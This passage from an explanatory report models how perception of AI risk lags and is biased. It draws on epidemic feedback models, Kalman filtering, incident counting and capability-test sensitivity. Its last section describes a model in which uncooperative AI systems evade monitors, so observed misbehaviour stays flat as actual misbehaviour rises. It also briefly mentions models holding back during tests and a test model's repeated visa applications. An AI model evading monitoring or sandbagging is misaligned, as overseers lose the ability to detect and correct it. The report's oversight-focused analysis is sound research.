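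The transmission rate $\beta$ starts from a base rate $\beta_0$, adjusted for weather by $w$. Perceived risk $f'$ is a stock that follows the death rate per person, as in the stock equation above. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly people react. If $\gamma$ is 1, transmission halves when $\alpha f'$ reaches 1 and falls to a quarter when it reaches 3. The equation doesn't separate government stay-at-home orders from private decisions to stay home.

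SEIRb has separate lags for rising and falling risk, because people may react to growing danger faster than they drop their precautions. The same approach could be useful for AI. Suppose perceived AI risk had a 3-month lag when rising and a 12-month lag when falling. While the danger grew, decision-makers would see as much of it as the 3-month rows of the table show. If the danger then vanished, perceived risk would still be at 61% of its old level six months later, compared with 14% if the lag were 3 months in both directions.

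Rahmandad and colleagues first studied 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths that other teams had sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The forecasts came from 61 models, were made between April 2020 and March 2021, and covered 1 to 20 weeks ahead. The researchers then ran SEIRb as if on 46 past dates, giving it only the data available before each date. SEIRb beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is hard to beat because a median discards outliers. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it ranked second among the individual models.

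Without its behavioural feedback, SEIRb did significantly worse than the median forecast and worse than most individual models. Resetting the model to match recent data before each forecast also helped, but only up to about eight weeks ahead. Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm only one other model that generated people's reactions from the course of the epidemic. That model switched restrictions on and off when projected deaths crossed 8 per million people per day, and it was among the best at long-range forecasts.

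The feedback may also explain why many models predicted deaths less accurately than the simple assumption that deaths would stay at their latest level. People take more precautions as deaths rise and fewer as deaths fall, until each infected person infects about one other. Deaths then tend to level off for a while.

This test was retrospective, and Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them design the model. The epidemics in different US states were also linked, so the thousands of comparisons were not all independent. But hindsight doesn't easily explain the gap between SEIRb with and without behaviour, because the two versions shared most of their design.

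*Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (Omori, Ito and colleagues, 2026) supports the same idea with different mathematics. In its model, caution rises with the logarithm of reported cases and wears off as people get used to the danger. In all seven regions studied, the model fitted the 2020 waves better than models driven by policy alone or by phone-location data, even after a penalty for complexity. It later failed in Hong Kong and Qatar, where it predicted winter surges that never came, perhaps because contact tracing and quarantine held cases down. If people responded to AI risk in the same logarithmic way, and the hazard doubled every 7 months, their caution would rise by only a fixed amount with each doubling.

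These studies support using a separate perceived-risk variable for AI, but they give no values for its lags. Daily reports of COVID-19 deaths gave people direct evidence of the danger. There is no such count of AI catastrophes, so people have to judge AI risk from indirect signals. Even with daily case counts, Omori and colleagues found it hard to distinguish the public's delay from the government's.

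### Overshoot and repeated waves

A delayed response can let a danger climb far past the level at which people meant to stop it. The standard equation for this comes from population biology, and Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, reviews its behaviour:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x(t)\left[1-\frac{x(t-T)}{K}\right]$$

Let $x$ be the hazard and $K$ the level at which people want it to stop growing. People restrain the hazard according to its level $T$ months earlier. When $x$ passes $K$, that earlier level is still below $K$, so $x$ keeps rising for another $T$ months. Later, when $x$ has fallen back below $K$, people keep restraining it because they are still responding to a level above $K$.

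The outcome again depends on $gT$. When $gT$ is below about 0.37, the hazard approaches $K$ without oscillating. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the hazard overshoots $K$ and then settles through shrinking oscillations. Above 1.57, the oscillations never die out. At 1.57, each oscillation lasts four times the delay, which would be four years for a 12-month lag.

With a 12-month lag and 7-month doubling, $gT$ is 1.19. A hazard that starts far below $K$ peaks at about one and a half times $K$ and then settles. With 4-month doubling, $gT$ is 2.08, so the hazard first peaks at just over three times $K$ and keeps rising and falling indefinitely.

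Epidemic models show the same pattern under certain conditions. *A Dynamical Framework for Modeling Fear of Infection and Frustration* (Johnston and Pell, 2020) treats fear of infection and social distancing as stocks. When both respond instantly, no waves appear. If only distancing lags, waves appear but die out, and if fear lags as well, they can continue indefinitely. Andò and colleagues find that a single stock of remembered infections never causes lasting waves in their model, whereas two stocks in a row or a fixed delay can. A forecaster who chooses a single stock for convenience may therefore rule out lasting waves without meaning to.

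Whether swings occur depends on the strength of the response as well as the lag. In Johnston and Pell's simulations, a sharp, almost switch-like response to rising infections produced lasting waves, while a gentle response with the same lags produced none. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) likewise finds that a lag destabilises an epidemic only when the response is strong enough. Rules that trigger no response until a threshold is crossed, and then a large one, are therefore the most likely to cause swings.

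Some evidence from real epidemics fits this picture. *A model of behavioural response to risk accurately predicts the statistical distribution* (Costello, Watts and Howe, 2023) describes a model in which people adjust their contacts according to infection numbers from a fixed time earlier. Infections overshoot and then swing around the level of risk that people accept. The model predicts that the median number of people infected by each case will be 1, and data from 190 countries gave a range of 0.99 to 1.01. This alone is modest support, since any disease that neither dies out nor keeps growing must average about 1. But two further predictions, about how infection numbers vary, also matched the data without being tuned to it.

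Repeated waves are less certain for AI than overshoot. Infections fall within weeks once people stay apart, but halting AI development doesn't remove the systems that already exist. If people could stop the hazard from growing but couldn't reduce it, it would stay at its first peak, which is one and a half times the intended level in one example and three times in the other. Waves would occur only if people adopted measures that lower the hazard, such as restrictions on who may use the most capable models, and later relaxed them.

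Ruan also reports that lasting waves cannot occur, however long the delay, if part of the braking responds to current conditions and is at least as strong as the delayed part. For AI, the immediate braking would have to come mostly from the companies, which see the evidence first but may be competing too hard to slow down in response.

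## How should noisy evidence change an estimate of risk?

Noisy evidence should move an estimate of risk only part of the way towards what the evidence indicates. How far it should move depends on how noisy the evidence is and how fast the risk can change. Statisticians know the exact answer for one simple case, and it implies that even decision-makers who use noisy evidence as well as possible will look slow.

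### A hidden level and a noisy reading

Suppose a government gets a reading of AI risk every quarter, perhaps the average of several outside assessors' estimates. The logarithm of the hazard rate is easier to work with than the rate itself, because people who misjudge a rare danger tend to be wrong by a factor of two or ten rather than by a fixed amount. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling. If $x_t$ is the true log hazard in quarter $t$, which nobody sees, and $y_t$ is the reading, then

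$$x_t = x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The drift $u_t$ is a random step, up or down, with variance $q$. The noise $v_t$ has variance $r$. Both average zero. The government compares each reading with its previous estimate, and the difference is the surprise. The *gain* $K$ is the share of the surprise that it builds into the next estimate, from 0 to 1:

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - \hat x_{t-1})$$

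If the estimate was 0.1% a month and the new reading is 0.4%, the reading is two doublings above the estimate. With a gain of 0.27, the estimate rises by 27% of that gap, or 0.54 doublings, to about 0.145%.

The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gives the best gain at every step. It keeps track of a variance $P$, which measures how wrong the estimate is likely to be. Before each reading, $P$ grows by $q$, because the risk may have drifted since the last one. The gain is then

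$$K = \frac{P+q}{P+q+r}$$

and after the reading the variance shrinks to $(1-K)(P+q)$. So an estimate much shakier than the reading should move most of the way, and one much firmer than the reading should hardly move.

To see this at work, take an invented case in which the drift variance is one tenth of the noise variance. A typical reading is wrong by one doubling, and the true hazard typically moves by about 25% a quarter. A government that starts out very unsure, with a typical error of three doublings, should use a gain of 0.90 on the first reading, then 0.50, 0.38 and 0.32. The gain soon settles, because the uncertainty that each reading removes comes to equal the uncertainty that drift adds. If $s$ is the ratio $q/r$, the steady gain is

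$$K = \frac{\sqrt{s^2+4s}-s}{2}$$

For $s = 0.1$ this is 0.27. The typical error of the estimate is then about half a doubling.

That early uncertainty affects perceived risk as well as the gain. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a government needs the average of the hazards it considers possible, and a few very high ones raise that average. If errors in the log hazard follow a bell curve and are typically three doublings, the average hazard is 8.7 times the middle estimate. With errors of half a doubling, it is only 7% higher. Readings that reduce the uncertainty can therefore greatly lower perceived risk even if the middle estimate stays the same.

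### Muth's result

The filter's estimate is a weighted average of all past readings. With a gain of 0.27, the latest reading gets 27% of the weight, the one before it 20%, and the one before that 14%, with each weight 0.73 times the previous one. This is exponential smoothing, the same rule that makes a stock of perceived risk lag behind actual risk.

In 1956, the economist Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income by exponential smoothing, but he defended the idea only as plausible. QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* describes how John Muth then asked what kind of income would make Friedman's rule the best possible forecast. Muth's answer, published in 1960, was a random walk observed with noise, as in the equations above. For such a series, the current smoothed estimate is the best forecast for every future quarter.

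*The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* writes the change from one reading to the next as the drift, plus the new noise, minus the old noise. A reading that is too high by chance therefore raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount. With the invented variances, nearly half of any quarter's jump in the readings should on average reverse in the following quarter, which is the reason to discount it.

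This makes it hard to tell a careful government from a sluggish one. After a sudden, lasting rise in risk, a government with a gain of 0.27 would have taken in 27% of the rise after one reading and 72% after four. The average age of its information, counting from the latest reading, is

$$\frac{1-K}{K} = 2.7 \text{ quarters}$$

or about 8 months. An outside observer might conclude that officials were ignoring the evidence, when they were weighting it correctly. Noisier evidence makes the lag longer. In QuantEcon's worked example, the noise has five times the standard deviation of the drift, which gives a gain of 0.18, and with quarterly readings the lag would be nearly 14 months.

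Better readings would let such a government react faster, whereas urging it to do so with its current readings would make its estimates worse. If it averaged four independent readings every three months instead of one, the noise variance would fall by three quarters, the best gain would rise to 0.46, and the lag would drop from 8.1 months to 3.5. Because the lag depends on the noise, a forecaster who assumes better testing should usually shorten the observation lag as well. People's revisions of published forecasts can show what gain they actually use.

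### When risk has a trend

Muth's result holds only if risk is as likely to drift down as up. If risk is growing steadily, exponential smoothing is no longer the best rule, and its errors no longer cancel.

Suppose the hazard in fact doubles every 7 months, or 0.43 doublings a quarter, and the filter allows for no trend. Each quarter the truth pulls 0.43 doublings further ahead, and each reading closes 27% of the gap. The gap stops widening once those two amounts are equal. That happens at 1.59 doublings just before a reading and

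$$\frac{1-K}{K}\times\frac{3}{7} = 1.16 \text{ doublings}$$

just after it. The estimate is then too low by a factor of 2.2, so decision-makers see 45% of the true hazard. When the hazard doubles every 4 months, the factor is 4.1.

This is worse than the stock of perceived risk with the same average age, under which they would see 55%. The stock does better because it averages the hazard itself. If it averaged the hazard's logarithm instead, it would lose this advantage and exactly match a fixed delay of 8.1 months. A forecaster who models perception as a stock therefore has to decide whether people average risks or their orders of magnitude.

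In the running example, decision-makers with this filter would act 8 to 11 months late, depending on when the next reading was due. By the time their action took effect, the hazard would be between 0.40% and 0.54%, compared with 0.18% under perfect sight.

They would also be overconfident. The filter calculates a 95% range of about one doubling either side of the estimate, but the true value would normally lie outside it. They could detect the error from the surprises, which would average zero if the model were right but average 1.59 doublings upwards when there is an unnoticed trend. A year of readings that are all higher than expected is therefore strong evidence of a trend.

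If officials know the growth rate, they can remove the shortfall by adding a trend term, which raises the estimate by 0.43 doublings each quarter before they compare it with the reading. This does not make the estimate noisier. As with the correction for a stock, the estimate ends up too high if growth stops and nobody changes the trend term.

More realistically, decision-makers would have to estimate the growth rate from the same noisy readings. The filter then tracks both the level and its growth per quarter, with a separate gain for each. Suppose the growth rate typically changes by 0.1 doublings per quarter from one quarter to the next (another invented figure). The best gain for the level rises from 0.27 to 0.42, and the gain for growth is 0.08. If a flat hazard suddenly started doubling every 7 months, the estimate's average shortfall after each reading would peak at about 0.42 doublings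 after nine months and then shrink towards zero.

Adding a trend term lets twice as much noise variance into the estimate. Without the term, a fluke reading two doublings too high raises both this quarter's estimate and next year's forecast by a factor of 1.5. With it, the same reading raises this quarter's estimate by a factor of 1.8 and also makes growth look faster, which raises the forecast for a year ahead by a factor of 2.7. Officials who track the trend will therefore have more false alarms, especially about the future. Whether the trend term is worthwhile depends on how likely growth is. If the hazard doubles every 7 months, the term removes a persistent error of 1.16 doublings and raises the typical random error only from 0.52 to 0.65.

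### Counting incidents

Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from incidents rather than measurements, and long periods without an incident are also evidence. A standard model treats incidents as a *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently at some average rate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), a study of how to estimate catastrophic AI risks, uses the simplest estimate of that rate, the number of events $N$ divided by the number of months $T$, and gives the estimate's variance as the estimated rate divided by $T$. If no events have occurred, both the estimate and its variance are zero, which would seem to prove that there is no risk.

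The *gamma-Poisson model* avoids this by starting from a prior, a belief held before the data come in. The prior is a gamma distribution, with a shape $a$ and a rate $b$, and its mean is $a/b$. After $N$ incidents in $T$ months, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{a+N}{b+T}$$

The prior therefore works like a record of $a$ earlier incidents in $b$ earlier months. In an invented example with shape 1 and rate 20, officials begin by expecting 0.05 incidents a month. Twenty months without an incident halve that estimate to 0.025. A single incident at that point would raise it back to 0.05.

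Halving the estimate is the right response if the incident rate is constant. If the rate is growing, the same calculation can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the true rate starts at 0.01 a month and doubles every 7 months. There is a 53% chance of no incident in the first 20 months. In that case, officials would lower their estimate from 0.05 to 0.025 while the true rate rose from 0.01 to 0.072.

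The quiet early months mislead officials because the danger was much smaller then. If the danger doubles every 7 months, 20 quiet months provide only as much evidence about today's rate as 8.7 quiet months at that rate would. Even an endless quiet past would be equivalent to no more than 10.1 such months. Officials who began with the same estimate of 0.05 but allowed for the growth would raise it to 0.087 over those 20 quiet months. Quiet months are even weaker evidence if harm takes years to show.

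Giving old data less weight over time, as a higher gain does in the Kalman filter, makes this error worse. If officials cut the weight of their prior and of past months by 5% every month, 20 quiet months would bring the estimate down to 0.018. The same discounting helps once incidents start to arrive.

A better correction is to measure time from when a risk first becomes possible. In a version of their model where new dangers appear over time, Carpenter and colleagues divide each danger's count by the time since it emerged. If AI agents able to cause the incident in question had existed for only 5 of the 20 months, the estimate would fall to 0.04 instead of 0.025.

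### How much the starting belief matters

With so few incidents, the estimate can depend mostly on the prior. Suppose one official has the prior above and another has a prior with shape 1 and rate 200, so that the second expects a tenth as many incidents. After 20 months with the same evidence, whatever it is, their estimates still differ by a factor of 5.5. That factor would fall to 2 only after 160 months, more than 13 years. The strength of a prior matters as well as its mean. An official whose prior has shape 10 and rate 200 starts at 0.05 incidents a month, the same as the first official, but 20 quiet months lower that estimate only to 0.045.

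*Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024), an economic study that models AI risk with Bayesian statistics, makes the same point about existential risk: evidence is sparse, so prior probabilities have a disproportionate influence on estimates. Herzog also observes that technology has not driven humanity extinct in 250 years of industry. A low estimate based on that record and a constant rate would be fully subject to the growth problem, because nobody had advanced AI for nearly all of that time. The record also could not have included an extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it down.

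Regular readings reduce the influence of a prior much faster than rare incidents do. In the quarterly example with a steady gain of 0.27, the starting estimate keeps 28% of its weight after a year and 8% after two. Two governments with very different starting estimates would soon agree if they received the same readings and trusted them equally. If persistent disagreement about AI risk comes from priors, this suggests that people are learning from something closer to incident counts than to regular readings, or that they disagree about what the readings measure.

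### Counting the same evidence twice

Both models treat every observation as new information. Ten newspaper reports of one leaked test result contain little more information than the first report, so a reader who counted them as ten separate findings would react far too strongly.

If $n$ readings have the same noise variance and their errors have correlation $\rho$ with one another, they are worth only

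$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten readings are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. Suppose the government in the quarterly example received ten such readings at once. It should build 40% of the average surprise into its estimate. If it mistook them for independent, it would build in 79%. The shared part of the error behaves like bias.

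The difficulty with incidents is deciding what counts as one. The 20 visa applications from Anthropic's test model, one in May and 19 in August, could be one incident (a single model with a single fault), two, or 20. Combined with the 20 months in the invented example, these counts would give estimates of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.525 incidents a month. The Poisson assumption that incidents are independent rules out counting 20, since 19 applications from one model in one month were clearly connected, but it doesn't settle whether to count one or two.

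### Limited attention

A gain below 1 can also come from the reader. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s, people could have accurate information but can absorb only so much of it, so they act on a blurred version and choose where to spend their attention. Sims measured attention in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For the drifting log hazard, a person who takes in $\kappa$ bits each quarter has a steady gain of

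$$K = 1 - 2^{-2\kappa}$$

Processing one bit of information a quarter gives a gain of 0.75, and processing 0.23 bits gives 0.27. An official with perfect data who can process only 0.23 bits a quarter would therefore lag as far behind as one who has plenty of time but whose noisy data also gives a gain of 0.27.

The figure of 0.23 bits makes better sense as the amount of information that changes the official's estimate, after other work has taken up much of their attention, than as all the information they absorb. Anyone who reads a one-page briefing absorbs more than 0.23 bits.

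The two explanations call for different remedies, so more tests would help an official whose data are noisy but could hurt one who is short of time by giving them more to read. The explanations also predict different behaviour after a shock. Sims's theory implies that people pay more attention to a subject when mistakes about it become more serious, so a dramatic incident could raise the gain and shorten the lag from then on. In a Kalman filter with fixed variances, the steady gain stays the same however large the surprise. A forecaster who expects warning shots to make governments more attentive therefore implicitly assumes that the gain can change.

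### CENTRY, a filter for AI risk

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (November 2026) proposed applying this kind of filter to AI systems already in use. Their model represents risk as three slowly changing hidden states, one each for risk from the system's data, hardware and algorithms, and estimates them from the system's inputs and behaviour. A fourth, faster state absorbs ordinary fluctuations in behaviour, so that one odd answer isn't mistaken for a lasting change. For a single hidden state that follows a random walk, their formula for the remaining uncertainty leads to the same steady gain as above.

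In their worked example, an AI assistant answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The model gives a 96% chance that the assistant will reply cautiously, for instance by citing a source or suggesting a review. The assistant instead replies confidently that no special review is needed. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a 4% event scores 3.2, above the example's alert level of 2.5. The model then gives a 98% probability that the risk from data is raised. In response, the monitor cuts off a low-quality source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence.

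Banerjee and Raju separate surprise from risk. An unexpected answer may be harmless, and a harmful one may be expected, as when everyone has got used to a danger. Their model therefore recalculates risk after every interaction, surprising or not. To avoid a subtle form of double counting, they add the model's own guess about what caused an incident to its training examples as established only after separate evidence has confirmed it.

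All the numbers in the example are illustrative. After the intervention, the forecast probability of raised data risk drops from 98% to 2% before the assistant has answered another question, entirely because of an assumption about how well the intervention works. The next observations could reverse the drop, but if a regulator relaxed because of the forecast, perceived risk would fall without any evidence that the intervention had succeeded.

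The paper proves a limit on the average time the model takes to detect a rise in risk. The proof requires the filter to learn immediately how the drift has changed, and the risk to then settle at a new level. Neither condition holds when a hazard keeps doubling and the filter allows for no trend, so the proof doesn't cover the most important case here. One of the paper's formulas implies that 40 independent observations are enough to tell a data problem from an algorithm problem with 95% confidence, if the shift is as large as the typical noise. But Banerjee and Raju warn that successive interactions with an AI system are often related. If the errors in these interactions had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, no number of interactions would provide more information than 10 independent ones.

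The model has not yet been tested on a real system, and it estimates the expected harm from one deployed system rather than the chance of a global catastrophe. It is mainly useful to forecasters as a template for an observation equation in which different sources of danger produce different signals.

### Risks that nobody has listed

If officials give an event a probability of zero, or never think of it, no number of readings about other events will raise their estimate of it. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known to God alone. They warn of the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

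Their remedy is to deliberately move events from the third group to the second. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and what it would cost. They then repeat the process with a new story. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

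Carpenter and colleagues derive how much an analyst who counts only the scenarios they notice will underestimate expected losses. The shortfall for each scenario is its rate times its average cost times the chance that the analyst overlooks it. Three invented scenarios, each expected once in 50 years at a cost of $100 billion, would together add $6 billion a year to expected losses. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing each would on average count $1.5 billion of that and miss $4.5 billion.

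But this only measures how close the analyst comes to the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the underwriters had set every probability three times too high, the true figure would be $2 billion, and the analyst's $1.5 billion would be much closer than their $6 billion. Without actual catastrophes to compare with, the error would be hard to detect. The mathematics shows that imagining more dangers raises the estimate, but the claim that this improves the estimate depends on the underwriters' judgement.

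The proposal separates the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who assess them because a vivid story can frighten its writers into overrating its chances. An underwriter reading it for the first time may decide that it needs too many things to go wrong at once. The paper also considers the opposite outcome, in which over-anxious underwriters push the total risk estimate past a level at which a regulator would halt AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute an inflated one.

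In a model of perceived risk, imagined events produce a kind of change that filtering and counting do not. A convincing description of a danger can make perceived risk jump without any incident, new test result or change in true risk. The adjustment can also leave perceived risk too low. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked through a long list of catastrophes may come to underrate any that it omits.

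## How late and how biased are warnings from tests and reports?

Safety tests tend to understate danger, and incident reports come from people who may have reasons to stay silent or to exaggerate. The filters described so far can't correct these biases, so a forecaster has to model how testers and reporters produce their warnings.

### The highest danger that tests detect

Bova and colleagues model safety testing with a single scale, $y$, on which more severe dangerous abilities rank higher. Testers estimate a system's hidden level, $y_t$, as $\hat y$, the highest level at which any test has detected a danger.

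Testers don't find everything. Their *test sensitivity*, $r(y)$, measures how likely they are to detect a danger at each level. To see how it works, imagine testers searching downwards from the true level in small steps. In a step of width $dy$ they have a chance $r(y)\,dy$ of detecting the danger, and they stop at the first success. The estimate ends up at or below some level $\hat y$ only if every step above that level fails. Multiplying all those chances of failure together gives the distribution of the estimate:

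$$F(\hat y) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

This is the same calculation as the chance of getting through many months without an event, with levels of danger in place of months.

If sensitivity is a constant $k$, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than $s$ units is $e^{-ks}$. The average shortfall is

$$\frac{1-e^{-k y_t}}{k}$$

which starts at zero and soon settles near $1/k$. It is half a unit when $k$ is 2, and two units when $k$ is 0.5. Running the same tests again doesn't help, because the model assumes that they would give the same results. New, independent tests do help. Twice as many at every level would double $k$ and halve the shortfall.

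If one unit on the danger scale were one doubling of the hazard (an invented conversion), testers whose estimates were two units too low would see a quarter of the true hazard. If the hazard doubled every 7 months, testers with accurate but 14-month-old information would also see a quarter of it, so the estimates alone couldn't show whether testers were insensitive or slow.

Officials who knew $k$ could correct the bias by adding $1/k$ to each estimate. But Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, and concluded that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out.

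### What happens when tests thin out

In the paper's illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step. Decision-makers want to know when it passes 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. In the second pair of cases, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests.

| Sensitivity | Above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
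|---|---|---|---|
| High | unchanged | almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Low | unchanged | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High | drops to 0.1 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Low | drops to 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag in the low case falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though testing has got worse. This is because the average includes only crossings that testers detect, and many of the late detections have become misses. If each miss counts as a lag of five steps, which is when danger reaches the top of the scale, the average rises from 1.8 steps to 2.8. Anyone who measures observation lags only from incidents that came to light could underestimate them in the same way.

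With high sensitivity, testers usually still notice the crossing, because they test well between levels 5 and 6, but they can't tell how far past that point the system has gone. By level 10, their estimate is on average 3.6 units too low, compared with half a unit if sensitivity had not fallen. If the hazard doubles with each unit, they would underestimate it by a factor of about 12.

Warnings also depend on where the tests sit relative to the threshold. If decision-makers set the threshold in the region with few tests, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%. If the tests are concentrated above the threshold, the lag grows by about one step and officials see no upward trend to prepare them. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

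They expect competition to lead companies to run fewer of the harder tests. Companies fund testing well at first, so the shortfall shrinks and people may conclude that they understand the dangers. AI systems then outgrow those early tests, and the shortfall widens quickly. A forecaster who measured testing accuracy while the shortfall was shrinking, and assumed that accuracy would last, would be too optimistic once it began to widen.

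The model assumes tests give no false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Real tests do produce false alarms, and because the estimate is the highest danger detected, a single false alarm can push it too high. If, for illustration, 100 independent tests for dangers that a system doesn't have each gave a false alarm 1% of the time, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. False alarms also give people an excuse to dismiss real warnings. Bova and colleagues warn that testers may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then, with a deadline close, spend their effort justifying the dismissal. The detection lag would be short in that case, but perceived risk would barely change.

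### When the budget excludes the hardest tasks

A later simulation in Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (2025) replaced the abstract danger scale with measured trends. It represents the ability of AI systems by their *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. In the simulation, the time horizon doubles every 7 months from 2025 to 2030, and evaluators test a new system every 3 months.

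A full evaluation covers tasks that the system would pass between 10% and 90% of the time. Evaluators who can't afford all of them drop the hardest first. Bova found that a task that takes a human twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run, so the hardest tasks use up most of the money. Halving the budget therefore removes only the tasks more than about half as long as the longest. But the cost of a full evaluation doubles every 7 months at constant prices, so a fixed budget that covered all of it at first would cover only an eighth after 21 months.

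The simulation compares two ways of turning results into a warning. A *weighted score*, which Bova treats as the usual approach, multiplies the success rate at each difficulty level by that level's weight and sums the products. A *logistic estimate* fits an S-shaped curve of success against difficulty and finds the difficulty at which success falls to 50%. The threshold is a time horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 290 hours of work.

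The weighted score gave late warnings unless evaluators had nearly the full budget, and in many runs it gave none at all. The logistic estimate worked well even after large budget cuts. An invented example shows why. Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty, with weights of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, and the tasks at each level are four times as long as those at the level before. A system exactly at the danger threshold passes 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the tasks at these levels, which gives it a score of 45.8, so evaluators set their alarm at that score.

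| Levels tested | Share of full cost | Highest possible score | Alarm late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 100 | no delay |
| Easiest four | 25% | 76 | 2 months |
| Easiest three | 6% | 54 | 12 months |
| Easiest two | 1.5% | 34 | never sounds |

Dropping the hard tasks removes points that a dangerous system would have earned, but the alarm threshold doesn't change. With only two levels left, even a system that passed every task would score too low to trigger the alarm. The logistic estimate uses the pattern of results across levels instead of the total score. The odds of success are 9 to 1 on the easiest level and 3 to 1 on the next. If the odds keep falling threefold per level, they are even at the third level, which is the right answer even though nobody ran tasks that hard.

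However, the simulation favours the logistic estimate because the simulated systems' success rates follow the same kind of curve it fits. Bova gave every simulated system the same slope, though slopes in the real data varied considerably. A real system might do well on every task up to some length and then fail abruptly, in which case extrapolating from the easy tasks would overstate its ability. The simulation also leaves out systems that hold back during tests, which would distort the results of both methods. It supports a firmer conclusion about weighted scores, which is that the alarm comes later if evaluators drop hard tasks from a benchmark without lowering the alarm level.

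### Does the 7-month trend still hold?

The 7-month trend holds only as a long-run average. METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, and the doubling time over 2019–2025 was still 196 days. But it was 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried.

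At the faster pace, models would reach Bova's threshold much sooner. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, which is 5.8 doublings short of the threshold. Closing that gap would take just over three years at the long-run pace, about two years at the post-2023 pace, and 17 months at the post-2024 pace. Testing every three months would also reveal less at the faster pace, because a time horizon that doubles every 89 days would double between tests, compared with growing by about a third if it doubles every 7 months.

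The shortage of hard tasks is real too. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. With METR's logistic method, the shortage shows up as a wide range of uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with 14 long tasks, and still 2.3 times with 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

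Time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raised time horizon estimates by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the post-2023 pace, a government that knew the growth rate exactly could still be wrong by about five months about when AI passed a threshold because of such an error.

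### When a clean record is not reassuring

AI systems themselves can affect how much of their misbehaviour people observe. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model in 2026 of whether people will keep control as AI does more of the work of building new AI. The model tracks the share of that work that is uncooperative, meaning that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour. Monitors catch only some of it:

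$$\text{observed rate} = \text{coverage} \times \text{actual rate}$$

Coverage improves as developers build better monitors, but falls as AI systems become more complex and uncooperative ones get better at avoiding detection. EleutherAI puts the observed rate today at about 2.5% and coverage at about 50%, so the actual rate would be about 5%. Coverage could plausibly be from 30% to 90%, which would put the actual rate between 2.8% and 8.3%.

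If the actual rate doubled to 10% while coverage halved to 25%, the observed rate would stay at 2.5%. In the observation equation, the bias factor $b$ would shrink as the danger grew. Officials with thousands of monitoring results might know the observed rate very precisely and still not know that anything had changed.

EleutherAI ran the model many times with different parameters and counted a path as high-risk if the uncooperative share rose above 10%. For every safe path, there was a high-risk path whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's rate indefinitely. A low observed rate therefore can't prove that things are going well. But the actual rate is at least as high as the observed one, so an observed rate of 20% would prove that things are going badly.

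Observed misbehaviour still carries some information. Uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of avoiding detection, so coverage usually falls after misbehaviour has begun to rise, and some of the rise is visible. One simple check compares the observed rate with today's level once AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Overall, 35% of the sampled paths end well. The share is 60% among paths where the observed rate at that point is at or below today's level, and 29% among paths where it is above.

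Those percentages imply that only about a third of the safe paths would pass the check. The other two-thirds would look worse than today and still end well, so officials who treated every failure as proof of danger would raise many false alarms. They would also miss the roughly one in eight high-risk paths that pass. Making the same check later, when AI contributes five times as much as people, gives a clearer signal but leaves less time to respond. About half the safe paths then pass, along with about one in fourteen of the high-risk ones.

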